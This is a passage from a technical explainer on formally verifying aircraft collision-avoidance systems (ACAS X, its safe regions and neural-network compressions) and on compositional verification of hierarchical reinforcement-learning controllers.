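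This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires one of the two options to be fixed in advance. In practice, ACAS X can choose after observing how the pilot flies, so a safeable counterexample may still be correctable.

The proof also has a gap. The KeYmaera theorem covers every sequence of safeable advisories, but a sequence ends if no safeable advisory is available. Jeannin and colleagues designed the region so that a safeable advisory is always available, but in 2016 they had not formally proved this.

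The comparison tested 16 sets of assumptions and took about 8 days on ten computers with 48 cores each. In the table below, the columns show when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories. The rows show how strongly the pilot may accelerate before complying; the permitted excess acceleration afterwards is half as large. Each entry is the number of safeable counterexamples, in millions.

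| Free acceleration | 0 s and 1 s | 1 s and 2 s | 3 s and 5 s | 5 s and 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

The totals range from 0.005 to 0.14 per cent of the grid, far below the 2.3 per cent for single advisories. They depend strongly on how the pilot flies before and while complying. With delays of 5 and 7 seconds, the count is 28 times as high in the last row as in the first.

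A lower counterexample count does not always mean a safer table. In the first row, longer pilot delays reduce the counterexamples from 266.3 million to 31.6 million but raise the unresolvable points from 11.03 billion to 11.64 billion. The delays do not improve the table's advice. At some points, the slower response leaves no provably safe alternative, so the advisory no longer counts as a counterexample.

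One safeable counterexample has the ownship descending at 2,000 ft/min, with the intruder 300 ft above it and descending at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 ft apart and closing at 90 ft/s, so they will be in horizontal conflict for about 7 seconds. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest follow-up is a descent at 2,500 ft/min, which is still slower than the intruder's. If the pilot starts it after 7 seconds, the ownship will be only 75 ft below the intruder by the end of the conflict period. Reversing into a climb at that point would also be too late. An immediate advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min would have avoided the near mid-air collision, even with a 5-second delay.

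### Between the grid points

Both comparisons examine grid points, but real aircraft are almost always between them. Interpolation can then select an advisory that is not the best one at any nearby grid point. Suppose that a cell has only one variable and three advisories, with these scores:

| Advisory | Left grid point | Middle of the cell | Right grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
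| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Level off | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The policy selects "climb" on the left of the cell, "level off" in the middle 40 per cent and "descend" on the right. Checking only the two grid points does not test whether levelling off is safe in that middle region.

If all corners of a cell have the same best advisory, interpolation selects it throughout the cell. Jeannin and colleagues consider it sufficient to check the corners in this case. Checking only the corners also requires that no unsafe spot lies between safe corners, as the pillar did between the grid points in the earlier corridor. If the corners have different best advisories, they propose to flag the cell when any advisory is selected somewhere in it and unsafe somewhere in it. This is conservative because the advisory may be unsafe only where it is not selected, so they would divide flagged cells into smaller ones and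 check again.

Jeannin and colleagues had not carried out this analysis for the whole table by 2016, so they call their comparison a thorough test of the table "but not a verification". The KeYmaera proof establishes that the safe regions are correct, but the comparison shows only which grid points agree with them.

The comparison also assumes that ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. In the "do not climb" encounter, an error of 5 ft/s in the intruder's vertical speed would change its predicted altitude by 111 ft when the aircraft pass. The comparison leaves out encounters with several intruders and the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight.

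### Intruders that manoeuvre

The safe regions assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. This is a serious restriction, because an intruder that accelerates vertically at only 1 ft/s² for 20 seconds ends up 200 ft from its predicted altitude. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The proof covers the intruder's worst moves, so it also covers a confused pilot who turns the wrong way. It does not assume that the intruder's pilot wants a collision.

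Let c be the intruder's greatest vertical acceleration. For an advisory to climb, the ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c until it reaches the required speed relative to the intruder, and then at c. Whatever the intruder does, the ownship's relative acceleration is at least a until it reaches that speed, so the original safe region still applies. The ownship must be more manoeuvrable than the intruder, because it has to accelerate at a + c. If a and c are both g/4, it must be able to accelerate at g/2.

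The earlier theorem covers every pilot who complies with the advisory, but the game theorem proves only that a successful manoeuvre exists. The pilot has to find that manoeuvre, which may require twice the acceleration that the ACAS X designers expect. The required vertical speed is also relative to the intruder, so it changes whenever the intruder changes speed. A pilot who follows "climb 1,500" with an acceleration of g/4 therefore has no guarantee against a manoeuvring intruder.

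Cleaveland and colleagues verified seven versions of the model in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. These cover vertical manoeuvres with one or two advisories, and limited horizontal manoeuvres with one advisory. The simplest proof has 163 steps and takes 18 seconds to check, while the proof for two advisories and a vertically manoeuvring intruder has 2,782 steps and takes about 23 minutes. Cleaveland and colleagues do not report a new comparison with the ACAS X table.

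A 2017 method by Kouskoulas and colleagues calculates all the altitudes two accelerating aircraft could reach. It checks whether a near mid-air collision is possible, but the user must specify the intruder's sequence of manoeuvres in advance.

### Probabilistic model checking of the design

In 2014, von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking, the finite-state approach described earlier, to an MDP based on an early ACAS X design. They calculated the probabilities of several undesirable events. Unlike the safe regions, this approach gives the probability of a bad outcome when the intruder's behaviour is random.

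Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis inherits the designers' assumptions, including the errors from dividing continuous motion into discrete states. It must also be repeated for every new version of the table, whereas the safe regions can be reused because they do not depend on the table's entries. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it implausible that an intruder would manoeuvre at random.

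These objections limit what the probabilities mean for real aircraft, but the two methods are complementary. The independent flight model also makes an unrealistic assumption, that the intruder flies straight, and a count of counterexamples does not show how often they arise. Model checking the MDP can show whether the policy achieves what its designers intended, and the independent flight model can reveal where the MDP is wrong.

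### Putting the safe regions into ACAS X

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to use the safe regions in the system itself:

1. The designers could give advisories outside the safe regions a prohibitively bad score when they solve the MDP.
2. A separate component could check the selected advisory in flight and replace it if it is not provably safe.
3. ACAS X could add the safe regions to the adjustments it already makes to the scores in flight.

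The first option requires no new component in the aircraft, but it needs a large enough penalty, as it did for the motor. Interpolation could still cause problems between grid points. The third option fits easily into the existing software, though the new score might conflict with others, such as the one for ground proximity.

The second option, a safety filter, has the strongest guarantee within the flight model because it checks the actual advisory after interpolation. But it would need a fallback for the more than 10 billion grid points where no advisory passes the test. If it used the single-advisory condition, it would reject many mild early advisories and cause the frequent alerts that the designers wanted to avoid. The safeable condition, which came a year later, would suit a filter better.

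### ACAS X in 2026

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, is now in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it gained approval for European airspace in March 2025 and is replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics. Regulators classify it as a last resort for when air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. According to Aviacionline's *Nuevos sistemas ACAS Xa aprobados para el espacio aéreo europeo*, aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes must carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS II. The European ATM Master Plan gives the end of 2035 as the date for full operational capability, so both systems will be in use for years.

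A collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025 led to several U.S. bills. The House of Representatives' *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act* (2026) would require the FAA to draw up a plan for wider use of ACAS X. The broader ALERT Act would extend ACAS Xa to more turbine-powered aeroplanes and require ACAS Xr for helicopters in the busiest airspace, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*. Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2031 as the deadline for collision avoidance systems on aeroplanes. A House committee approved the ALERT Act by 62 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*.

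ACAS Xa suppresses its alerts below certain altitudes. A provision in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* calls for the FAA to study whether these altitudes could be lower. No analysis of the table can address this limit, because a pilot does not benefit from a suppressed advisory even if the table's entry is provably safe.

The published counterexample counts are for run 13, a development version from 2015 whose timing components the developers were already changing. The counts do not show how many counterexamples remain in the equipment airlines use in 2026. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so engineers with access to the current version could repeat the comparison without a new proof if the advisories still have the same form.

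## Policies stored as neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, gives advisories to turn left or right. Solving its MDP produces a table of scores that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Deleting grid points where the scores change smoothly leaves 120 million points, which still need more than 2 GB. A policy smaller than about 120 MB would fit on existing certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) therefore replaces the table with a 2.4 MB neural network.

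The network is a long formula with adjustable weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. The last layer outputs one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are close to those in the table.

Small errors in the scores can change the advisory, because the two best scores are often almost equal. When Julian and colleagues trained a network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they favoured the wrong advisory raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and performance.

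Other policies are neural networks from the start. Deep reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error without building a table, so the network is the only form of the policy available to verify.

### Why a proof about the table does not carry over

A proof about a table does not cover a neural network that approximates it, because the network outputs different actions in some states. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compressed an early table for ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, into neural networks. The networks give the table's advisory in 94.4 per cent of its 121 million states and a different one in the remaining 6.8 million or so.

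A neural network that matches the ACAS sXu table at every grid point can still give different advisories elsewhere. The table uses the entry of the nearest grid point, so each entry applies to a whole cell. The network calculates new scores at every position and can switch advisories in the middle of a cell.

### Checking single outputs

A network verifier is a program that determines whether a network can give a particular output anywhere in a region of inputs. As an example, take a network whose only input is the distance x to an obstacle. The score for turning minus the score for going straight is

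d = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) − 0.2

and we want to prove that the network turns whenever x is between 0.5 and 2. Over this range the first term lies between 0.5 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so d lies between −0.7 and 1.8. This does not settle the question. If the verifier splits the range at 1.25, the same arithmetic gives a d of at least 0.05 in both halves, so the network always turns.

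ReluVal, one of the verifiers used for collision avoidance, works this way but also tracks how the terms depend on the inputs, which gives tighter ranges. Reluplex instead treats each ReLU as two linear cases and searches for an input that produces the forbidden output.

Verifying a network's output for every input may not settle whether the closed loop is safe. Suppose a robot is 5 m from a pillar that extends 1 m to either side of a centre line. The robot starts on this line, and at each step it moves 1 m forward and 0.5 m to the left or right. The network steers right if the robot is left of the line, and left otherwise. A verifier can prove that the network always commands a turn, but the robot goes left, right, left, right and left, and hits the pillar.

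Another network always steers left, except on the centre line 1 m from the pillar, where it goes straight. This network fails the check, but the robot is safe because it is already 2 m to the left by the time it is 1 m from the pillar.

Checking a network's outputs individually can establish that the closed loop is safe if the requirement on each output is derived from the system's dynamics. The closed loop is safe if every output keeps the system in an invariant set with no unsafe states. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) tried this approach in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, using the "safeable" regions from the ACAS X analysis. They tested VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system loosely based on an early ACAS Xa prototype. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has six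 hidden layers of 45 units.

These networks receive the time until the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally, but not the closing speed. The test therefore assumes the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate horizontally again. Julian and colleagues cut the regions into slices with straight edges because Reluplex needs linear constraints. For each slice, they checked whether the network could issue an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one was available.

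The 42,032 queries took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4 per cent. In 2,605 of them, the network's output was "clear of conflict". Some of these showed a real fault, because a collision was imminent and another advisory could still have prevented it.

Many other counterexamples lie on the boundary between two advisories. The region where climbing is not safeable can touch the region where descending is not safeable at a single point. To pass the test, the network must switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues suggest relaxing the test by excluding places where only one advisory is safeable. The test also does not show whether an aircraft following the network could reach the counterexamples.

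### Following the closed loop from cell to cell

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, combined a network verifier with the dynamics. They demonstrated this on collision avoidance and on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The method has five steps:

1. Split the state space into cells.
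2. Use the verifier to find every action that the network can output somewhere in each cell.
3. Mark the cells in which the system can start.
4. For each marked cell and each action possible in it, calculate the range of states one step later, and mark every cell that overlaps this range.
5. Repeat step 4 until it reaches an unsafe cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

Suppose that in one cell an intruder in level flight is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. The network can output both "climb" and "descend" in this cell, and the pilot accelerates at 12.2 ft/s² in the advised direction. One second later, the intruder is 204.1 to 216.1 ft above the ownship after a "descend" advisory, and 191.9 to 203.9 ft above it after a "climb" advisory. The analysis follows both possibilities from every point in the cell, although the network outputs only one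 advisory at each point.

The marked cells therefore cover every state the real system can reach, and usually some that it can't. If the set of marked cells stops changing and none of them is unsafe, the system has a hard bound with no time limit. If a marked cell is unsafe, the system may still be safe, and repeating the analysis with smaller cells may prove it.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the method to another set of VerticalCAS networks, with the intruder in level flight. The verifier took 5.5 CPU-hours with 653,600 cells. The aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically when they came within 500 ft horizontally, and the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later without containing a collision.

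This proof assumes that the pilot follows each climb or descent advisory with one exact acceleration. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed an error of 5 ft/s² in either direction, the proof still held, but the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft. With an error of 6 ft/s², the separation fell to 12 ft, so the proof failed.

The proof also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. The network would advise a descent, then repeatedly reverse its advice because the aircraft was still climbing in response to an older advisory. The robot in front of the pillar had the same fault. A rule that blocked a second reversal restored the proof.

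For HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns, the speeds were fixed at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 227 CPU-hours. It proved a separation of 1,046 ft if the ownship turned at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flew straight, but the proof failed if these assumptions were relaxed even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for advisories in the MDP and trained new networks, which issued advisories more often and remained provably safe with errors of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates. With equal speeds, no proof succeeded, partly because the approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could.

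Irfan and colleagues applied the method to the ACAS sXu networks and the table they were trained on, again with fixed speeds. The table below gives the horizontal separation that the analysis could guarantee at the moment vertical separation is lost; safety requires 500 ft.

| Error allowed in turn rates | Neural networks | Original table |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
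| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

With an error of 0.1 degrees per second, a proof exists for the networks but not for the table. The table's lower figure may result from the approximation, so the missing proof does not show that the table is more dangerous.

Irfan and colleagues also checked individual outputs. They took blocks of neighbouring grid points with the same advisory and tested whether the network gave that advisory throughout each block. In a sample of these blocks, the median network did so in 99.66 per cent of the volume, but the worst network did so in only 67 per cent. The closed loop was still provably safe because these deviations did not lead to a collision.

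### Bounding the probability of a collision

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a collision instead of trying to rule it out. In its model, the pilot responds to each advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

The cells become the states of an MDP. Its actions in cell c are the set A(c) of advisories that the network can output there. Each advisory a has several possible outcomes, and outcome i has probability pᵢ and leads to one of the cells in a set Cᵢ. The bound on the probability of a collision is

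x(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of x(c′)

The outer maximum selects the worst advisory, and the inner one selects the worst cell for each outcome. Suppose a cell has two possible advisories, each with three outcomes of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under "descend", the worst next cells have risks of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, which gives an expected risk of 0.033. Under "climb", they have risks of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives 0.028. The cell's bound is then 0.033, even if the network outputs "climb" almost everywhere in the cell.

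Smaller cells reduce both kinds of pessimism but take longer to process. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell only if the possible next cells differ widely in risk, or if the possible advisories do. They first tested this on VerticalCAS encounters in which the intruder starts out descending at 90 ft/s:

| Number of cells | Computing time | Bound on the probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
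| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have had 236 million.

The calculation for all vertical speeds took about 10 days on nine processor cores. If the aircraft start 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0605, or 0.0473 if both start in level flight. Simulation estimates were only slightly lower, so most of this risk probably comes from the assumed behaviour of the pilot and the intruder, not from the approximation. The model counts a collision only if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically at the moment they lose horizontal separation, so the bound does not cover the seconds that follow.

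*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies a related method, MOSAIC, to two policies learned by trial and error. One balances a pendulum, and the other balances a pole on a moving cart (the cartpole task). With probability 0.2, a fault makes the controller carry out an action twice.

MOSAIC starts with boxes of initial states, without needing a grid of the whole state space, and splits each box until the network outputs a single action in every part. It then calculates where each part can go, with and without the fault, and repeats the process for the resulting boxes. In the MDP, an adversary chooses the part of each box, and PRISM computes the highest probability of failure.

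Bacci and Parker could check policies up to 7 steps ahead. Their refined pendulum model had about 225,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes to analyse, while the cartpole model had 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. The bound was zero for some of the pendulum's starting positions and close to zero for much of the cartpole's starting region. But a training episode could last up to 1,000 steps, so a policy that passes this test could still fail after step 7.

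*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) added a non-probabilistic method without a time limit, which can use shapes with slanted sides instead of boxes. Bacci tested the method on cartpole, a bouncing ball and adaptive cruise control.

### Collisions with the early ACAS Xu networks

The most widely studied networks in this field are the 45 trained on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Researchers had mostly checked the networks' individual outputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed-loop system was safe over the full range of speeds, but found collisions.

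They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory at once with a perfect turn of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- "Clear of conflict" means flying straight.
- The sensors have no errors.
- A collision counts only if it occurs at one of the moments, one second apart, when the system issues an advisory.

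Bak and Tran round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so they can run the network on each one instead of using a network verifier. They then search backwards from the collisions. For each block of collision states and each possible last advisory, they calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. They keep only the states in which the network would have issued that advisory, and repeat the process from those. If no states remain, the block is safe. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, they have found a complete path to a collision.

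Rounding may have caused this collision, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft no longer collide, Bak and Tran round more finely and search again. They usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. In one encounter, a faster intruder approached from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path, but the network turned the ownship back into danger. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

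Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Batches of 1.5 million encounters averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft were at equal altitude and 0.07 when they also approached vertically. In the equal-altitude simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 ft/s.

Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof does not cover the original networks, so a manufacturer would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft to use the result. Bak and Tran suggest that installing it could make certification easier. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found a collision at 964 ft/s in the system with the original networks.

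The collisions are strong evidence against these 45 networks, because neither sensor errors nor slow responses can explain them. They are not evidence about the current ACAS Xu standard or ACAS Xa. They also do not show that compression was the cause, since Bak and Tran do not report what the original table would have done in the same encounters.

### Network size, dimension and time horizon

The table compares the scale of the successful closed-loop analyses. It counts only inputs that vary within a network, and the computing times come from different machines.

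| Analysis | Hidden layers | Inputs | Time limit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, vertical | 5 of 25 units | 3 | none | 5.5 CPU-hours for the verifier |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, horizontal | 5 of 25 units | 3 | none | 227 CPU-hours for the verifier |
| Katz and colleagues | 5 of 25 units | 4 | 40 s | 10 days on nine cores |
| Bacci and Parker, pendulum | 3 of 64 units | 2 | 7 steps | 50 minutes |
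| Bacci and Parker, cartpole | 3 of 64 units | 4 | 7 steps | 30 minutes |
| Bak and Tran, fast ownship | 6 of 50 units | 5 | none | 32 minutes |

These networks are tiny; one with five layers of 25 units has about 3,000 weights. The number of inputs is a harder limit than network size, because in the worst case the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues expect their method to work for controllers that receive a few physical quantities, but not for those that receive camera images. The figures date from 2019 to 2022, so they don't show the methods' limits in 2026.

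### Learned certificates

When the policy is a neural network, a program can train a second network to serve as the barrier function. The program samples states and adjusts the second network's weights to reduce violations of the barrier conditions. A verifier then checks the conditions at all states. If it finds a violation, the program adds that state to the training data and retrains the second network. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so the training method does not have to be proved correct.

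The corridor robot shows how such a check can work. Suppose that training has produced B(x) = x², whose expected value rises by at most 0.25 per step. The verifier tests a slightly weaker condition, a rise of at most 0.26, and calculates by how much each state exceeds it:

g(x) = E[B(x′)] − B(x) − 0.26 = −0.36x² − 0.01

The condition holds if g is never positive. Between the walls, the slope of g is at most 7.2, so g can rise by at most 7.2 · r between the centre of a cell and its edge, where r is half the cell's width. Since g is at most −0.01 at every centre, cells with r = 0.01/7.2 are small enough to ensure that g is never positive, and 7,200 of them cover the corridor. The bound for 100 steps is 0.26 instead of 0.25.

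Without the extra 0.01, g would be exactly 0 on the centre line, and this check would fail there however small the cells were. A larger allowance reduces the computation required but loosens the bound. With a permitted rise of 0.35, 720 cells are enough, and the bound is 0.35.

The check requires the same amount of computation for any number of steps, which is an advantage over methods that follow the system through time. That amount still depends on the number of variables, as it does for an abstraction.

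Steep certificates are also harder to check. The exponential function that gave the best bound for the corridor has a slope above 10³² at the walls, so using a single slope limit for the whole corridor would require far too many cells to check. A verifier can reduce this problem by computing a separate limit for each cell.

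## Hierarchical controllers

The successful closed-loop analyses of neural networks covered controllers with at most five varying inputs. A robot that fetches things throughout a building must handle far more, so engineers often split its controller into layers. A planner chooses a low-level policy, such as "cross this room and leave by the east door". That policy controls the motors until it succeeds or runs out of time, and then the planner chooses the next one.

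A verifier could treat both layers as one large policy with memory. Each state of the resulting Markov chain must record the physical state, the low-level policy in use and the number of steps that policy has left. For a maze with 1,600 physical states and 12 low-level policies, each limited to 100 steps, this flat product has up to 1.92 million states, which a model checker can handle. But the product soon becomes too large. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) tests a controller in a game with nine rooms of 400 cells each and 11 moving adversaries. If the agent and the adversaries can be in any cell, their positions alone allow 3,600¹², or about 5 × 10⁴², combinations. Changing one low-level policy would also require analysing the whole product again.

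### Contracts and the high-level model

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) checks each low-level policy separately and then combines the results. Each policy has its own contract, which requires it to reach an exit state from every entry state within T steps with probability at least p.

The planner can run one policy after another if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. Neary and colleagues call a collection of policies composable if each policy's exit set lies either completely inside or completely outside each entry set. After a policy succeeds, the planner can then determine which policies can start next without the exact exit state.

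The contracts define a high-level model, a small MDP in which each action runs a whole low-level policy. A state of this model represents all the physical states in which the same policies can start. The model also has a goal state and a failure state. Running policy c leads with probability p_c to the state that contains its exits, and with probability 1 − p_c to the failure state.

The composition theorem applies to any planner that chooses its actions from the state of the high-level model. If every contract holds, the real system is at least as likely to reach the goal as the high-level model is under the same planner.

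The proof works through one hand-over at a time. Suppose the planner runs policy 1 and then policy 2. Policy 1 reaches an exit state with probability at least p₁. Policy 2 succeeds with probability at least p₂ from each exit state, so its average over the exit states is also at least p₂, even if some are more likely than others. Both policies therefore succeed with probability at least p₁ · p₂. Repeating this step gives the bound for a route of any length. If the planner sometimes chooses at random, several routes may lead to the goal, and their probabilities are added.

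This argument does not require the stages to be independent. Policy 2 may do much better from some exits than from others, as long as its success probability is at least p₂ from every exit. But it must start at the hand-over without memory of earlier stages, because its success probability could otherwise depend on that memory, which the contract does not cover.

If each of three stages succeeds with probability at least 0.95, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. To guarantee 0.95 overall, each stage needs about 0.983, or 0.995 if there are ten stages. The true probability can be higher than the bound. Suppose policy 2 succeeds with probability 0.90 from one of policy 1's exit states and 0.99 from all others, and policy 1 ends in that state once in a hundred successes. Policy 2 then succeeds 98.9 per cent of the time, but the high-level model has to use the worst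 case, 0.90.

### The labyrinth experiment

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for robots that can observe their full state and tested it on a labyrinth. The later paper extends it to robots with a limited view. In both, the robot must cross the labyrinth with a probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it counts as failure.

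The simplest version has 1,600 states, each a position and orientation of the robot, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of producing the effect of a different action. Twelve low-level policies, each a small neural network, steer the robot across individual rooms. The designer specifies the entry and exit states for each policy, but the policies still have to be learned.

The method starts from the required success probability for the whole task and works out what each policy must achieve. An optimisation program looks for the policy success probabilities with the smallest sum that allow some planner to reach the goal with probability 0.95. A policy that the planner doesn't use can have a requirement of 0, so minimising the sum favours routes with few policies. Four policies run in sequence need a success probability of 0.987 each, a sum of 3.95, while five need 0.990 each, a sum of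 4.95.

The program then runs 50,000 training steps on the policy that is furthest below its required success probability. It estimates that policy's new success probability from 300 simulated runs and repeats the calculation with the new estimate. Once a policy has had 500,000 training steps, the program caps its required success probability at the level it has achieved.

The program first chose the direct route, which uses four policies and passes through the lava rooms. The policy for the upper lava room needed a success probability of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. No planner could then achieve 0.95 on this route, however good the other three policies were. The program switched to a longer route without lava, which uses five policies, and required 0.99 from each. After more training, the predicted total success probability rose above 0.95.

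The complete run took about 1.5 million training steps and 25 minutes on a laptop, while a single network trained on the whole task needed roughly 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison, because the layered system was given the start and end of each subtask.

In another version, the robot sees only a small image of its surroundings. The policy for the upper lava room reached 0.94, the predicted total for the direct route was 0.91, and the program again switched to the longer route. In a version with continuous motion, the controller rolls a ball through the labyrinth by applying forces to it. The layered system met its target after 450,000 steps, while a single network had not met it after 13 million.

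Contracts can also be reused. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained the system on them in turn. It learned three policies in the first labyrinth, then reused two of them and trained one more in the second. By the fourth, it already had every policy it needed, so the high-level model could predict the system's success there before it took a step.

The predictions closely matched the success rates of the complete controller in simulation. They are not proofs, because the theorem requires a lower bound for every entry state, and 300 runs from random entry states only estimate the average success probability. Even 300 successes in 300 runs would show only that this average is at least 0.985, with 99 per cent confidence. For five such policies, the product of the bounds is 0.926, with at least 95 per cent confidence that all five hold. Each policy would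 need 449 runs without a failure to raise the product to 0.95.

Testing the complete controller from its fixed starting point would take much less effort, since 59 runs without a failure are enough to establish a success probability of at least 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the policies separately is worth the extra effort if engineers want to reuse them. Engineers could also replace the tests with proofs. For the 1,600-state labyrinth, the recursion for a time limit would give each policy's exact success probability from every entry state.

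### Adding up the risk of an accident

The failure state of the high-level model covers both accidents and harmless delays. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.95, the other 0.05 may consist almost entirely of runs in which the robot is too slow. For a useful safety bound, each contract also needs a limit ε on the probability that the system enters an unsafe state while the policy is running, and this limit must hold from every entry state.

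The total risk is then at most the sum of the limits of the policies the planner runs. With a limit of 0.0001 each, 1,000 hand-overs have a total risk of at most 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of staying safe gives a slightly lower bound of about 0.095. After 10,000 hand-overs the sum reaches 1, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

If every ε is 0 and every run ends in an entry state of another policy, the number of hand-overs doesn't matter. The states that the combined system can visit form an invariant set that contains no unsafe states, so the system has a hard bound with no time limit.

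A safety bound also has to cover policies that run out of time. In the framework of Neary and colleagues, the planner stops when this happens. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stand still, but a drone needs a backup policy that can take over wherever the drone is. The backup policy's contract must therefore include every state in which another policy can run out of time.

### Exits outside the next policy's entry states

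At a hand-over in the continuous labyrinth, the ball must be within 0.5 m of a marked point and moving at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the next policy's contract covered speeds only up to 0.3 m/s, a ball arriving at 0.4 m/s would count as a success for the first policy but would lie outside the second policy's contract. The theorem would then give no bound for this pair, even if such arrivals were rare.

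An engineer could repair the hand-over by lowering the first policy's maximum exit speed to 0.3 m/s. Fewer of that policy's runs would then count as successes, so its p might fall. The engineer could instead extend the second policy's contract to cover entry speeds up to 0.5 m/s, but this might lower the second policy's p, because the contract has to hold from its worst entry state.

The system also has to recognise when it has reached an exit state. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops the low-level policy at that point. If a camera-based detector reports the exit too early, the next policy can start in a state its contract does not cover.

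Moving objects make entry states harder to describe. In the game that Delgrange and colleagues use, adversaries can move from room to room, so an entry state has to include their positions as well as the agent's. The adversaries' positions depend partly on how long the agent spent in earlier rooms.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Suppose a policy always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states but succeeds with probability 0.8 from the tenth. If a test starts from all ten equally often, the average success probability is 0.98. But if the previous policy always ends in the tenth state, the real success probability is 0.8.

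For a single stage, if no entry state is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure probability in use is at most k times the average from the test. In the example, k is 10 and the average is 0.02, so the bound is 0.2, which is the failure probability in the worst case.

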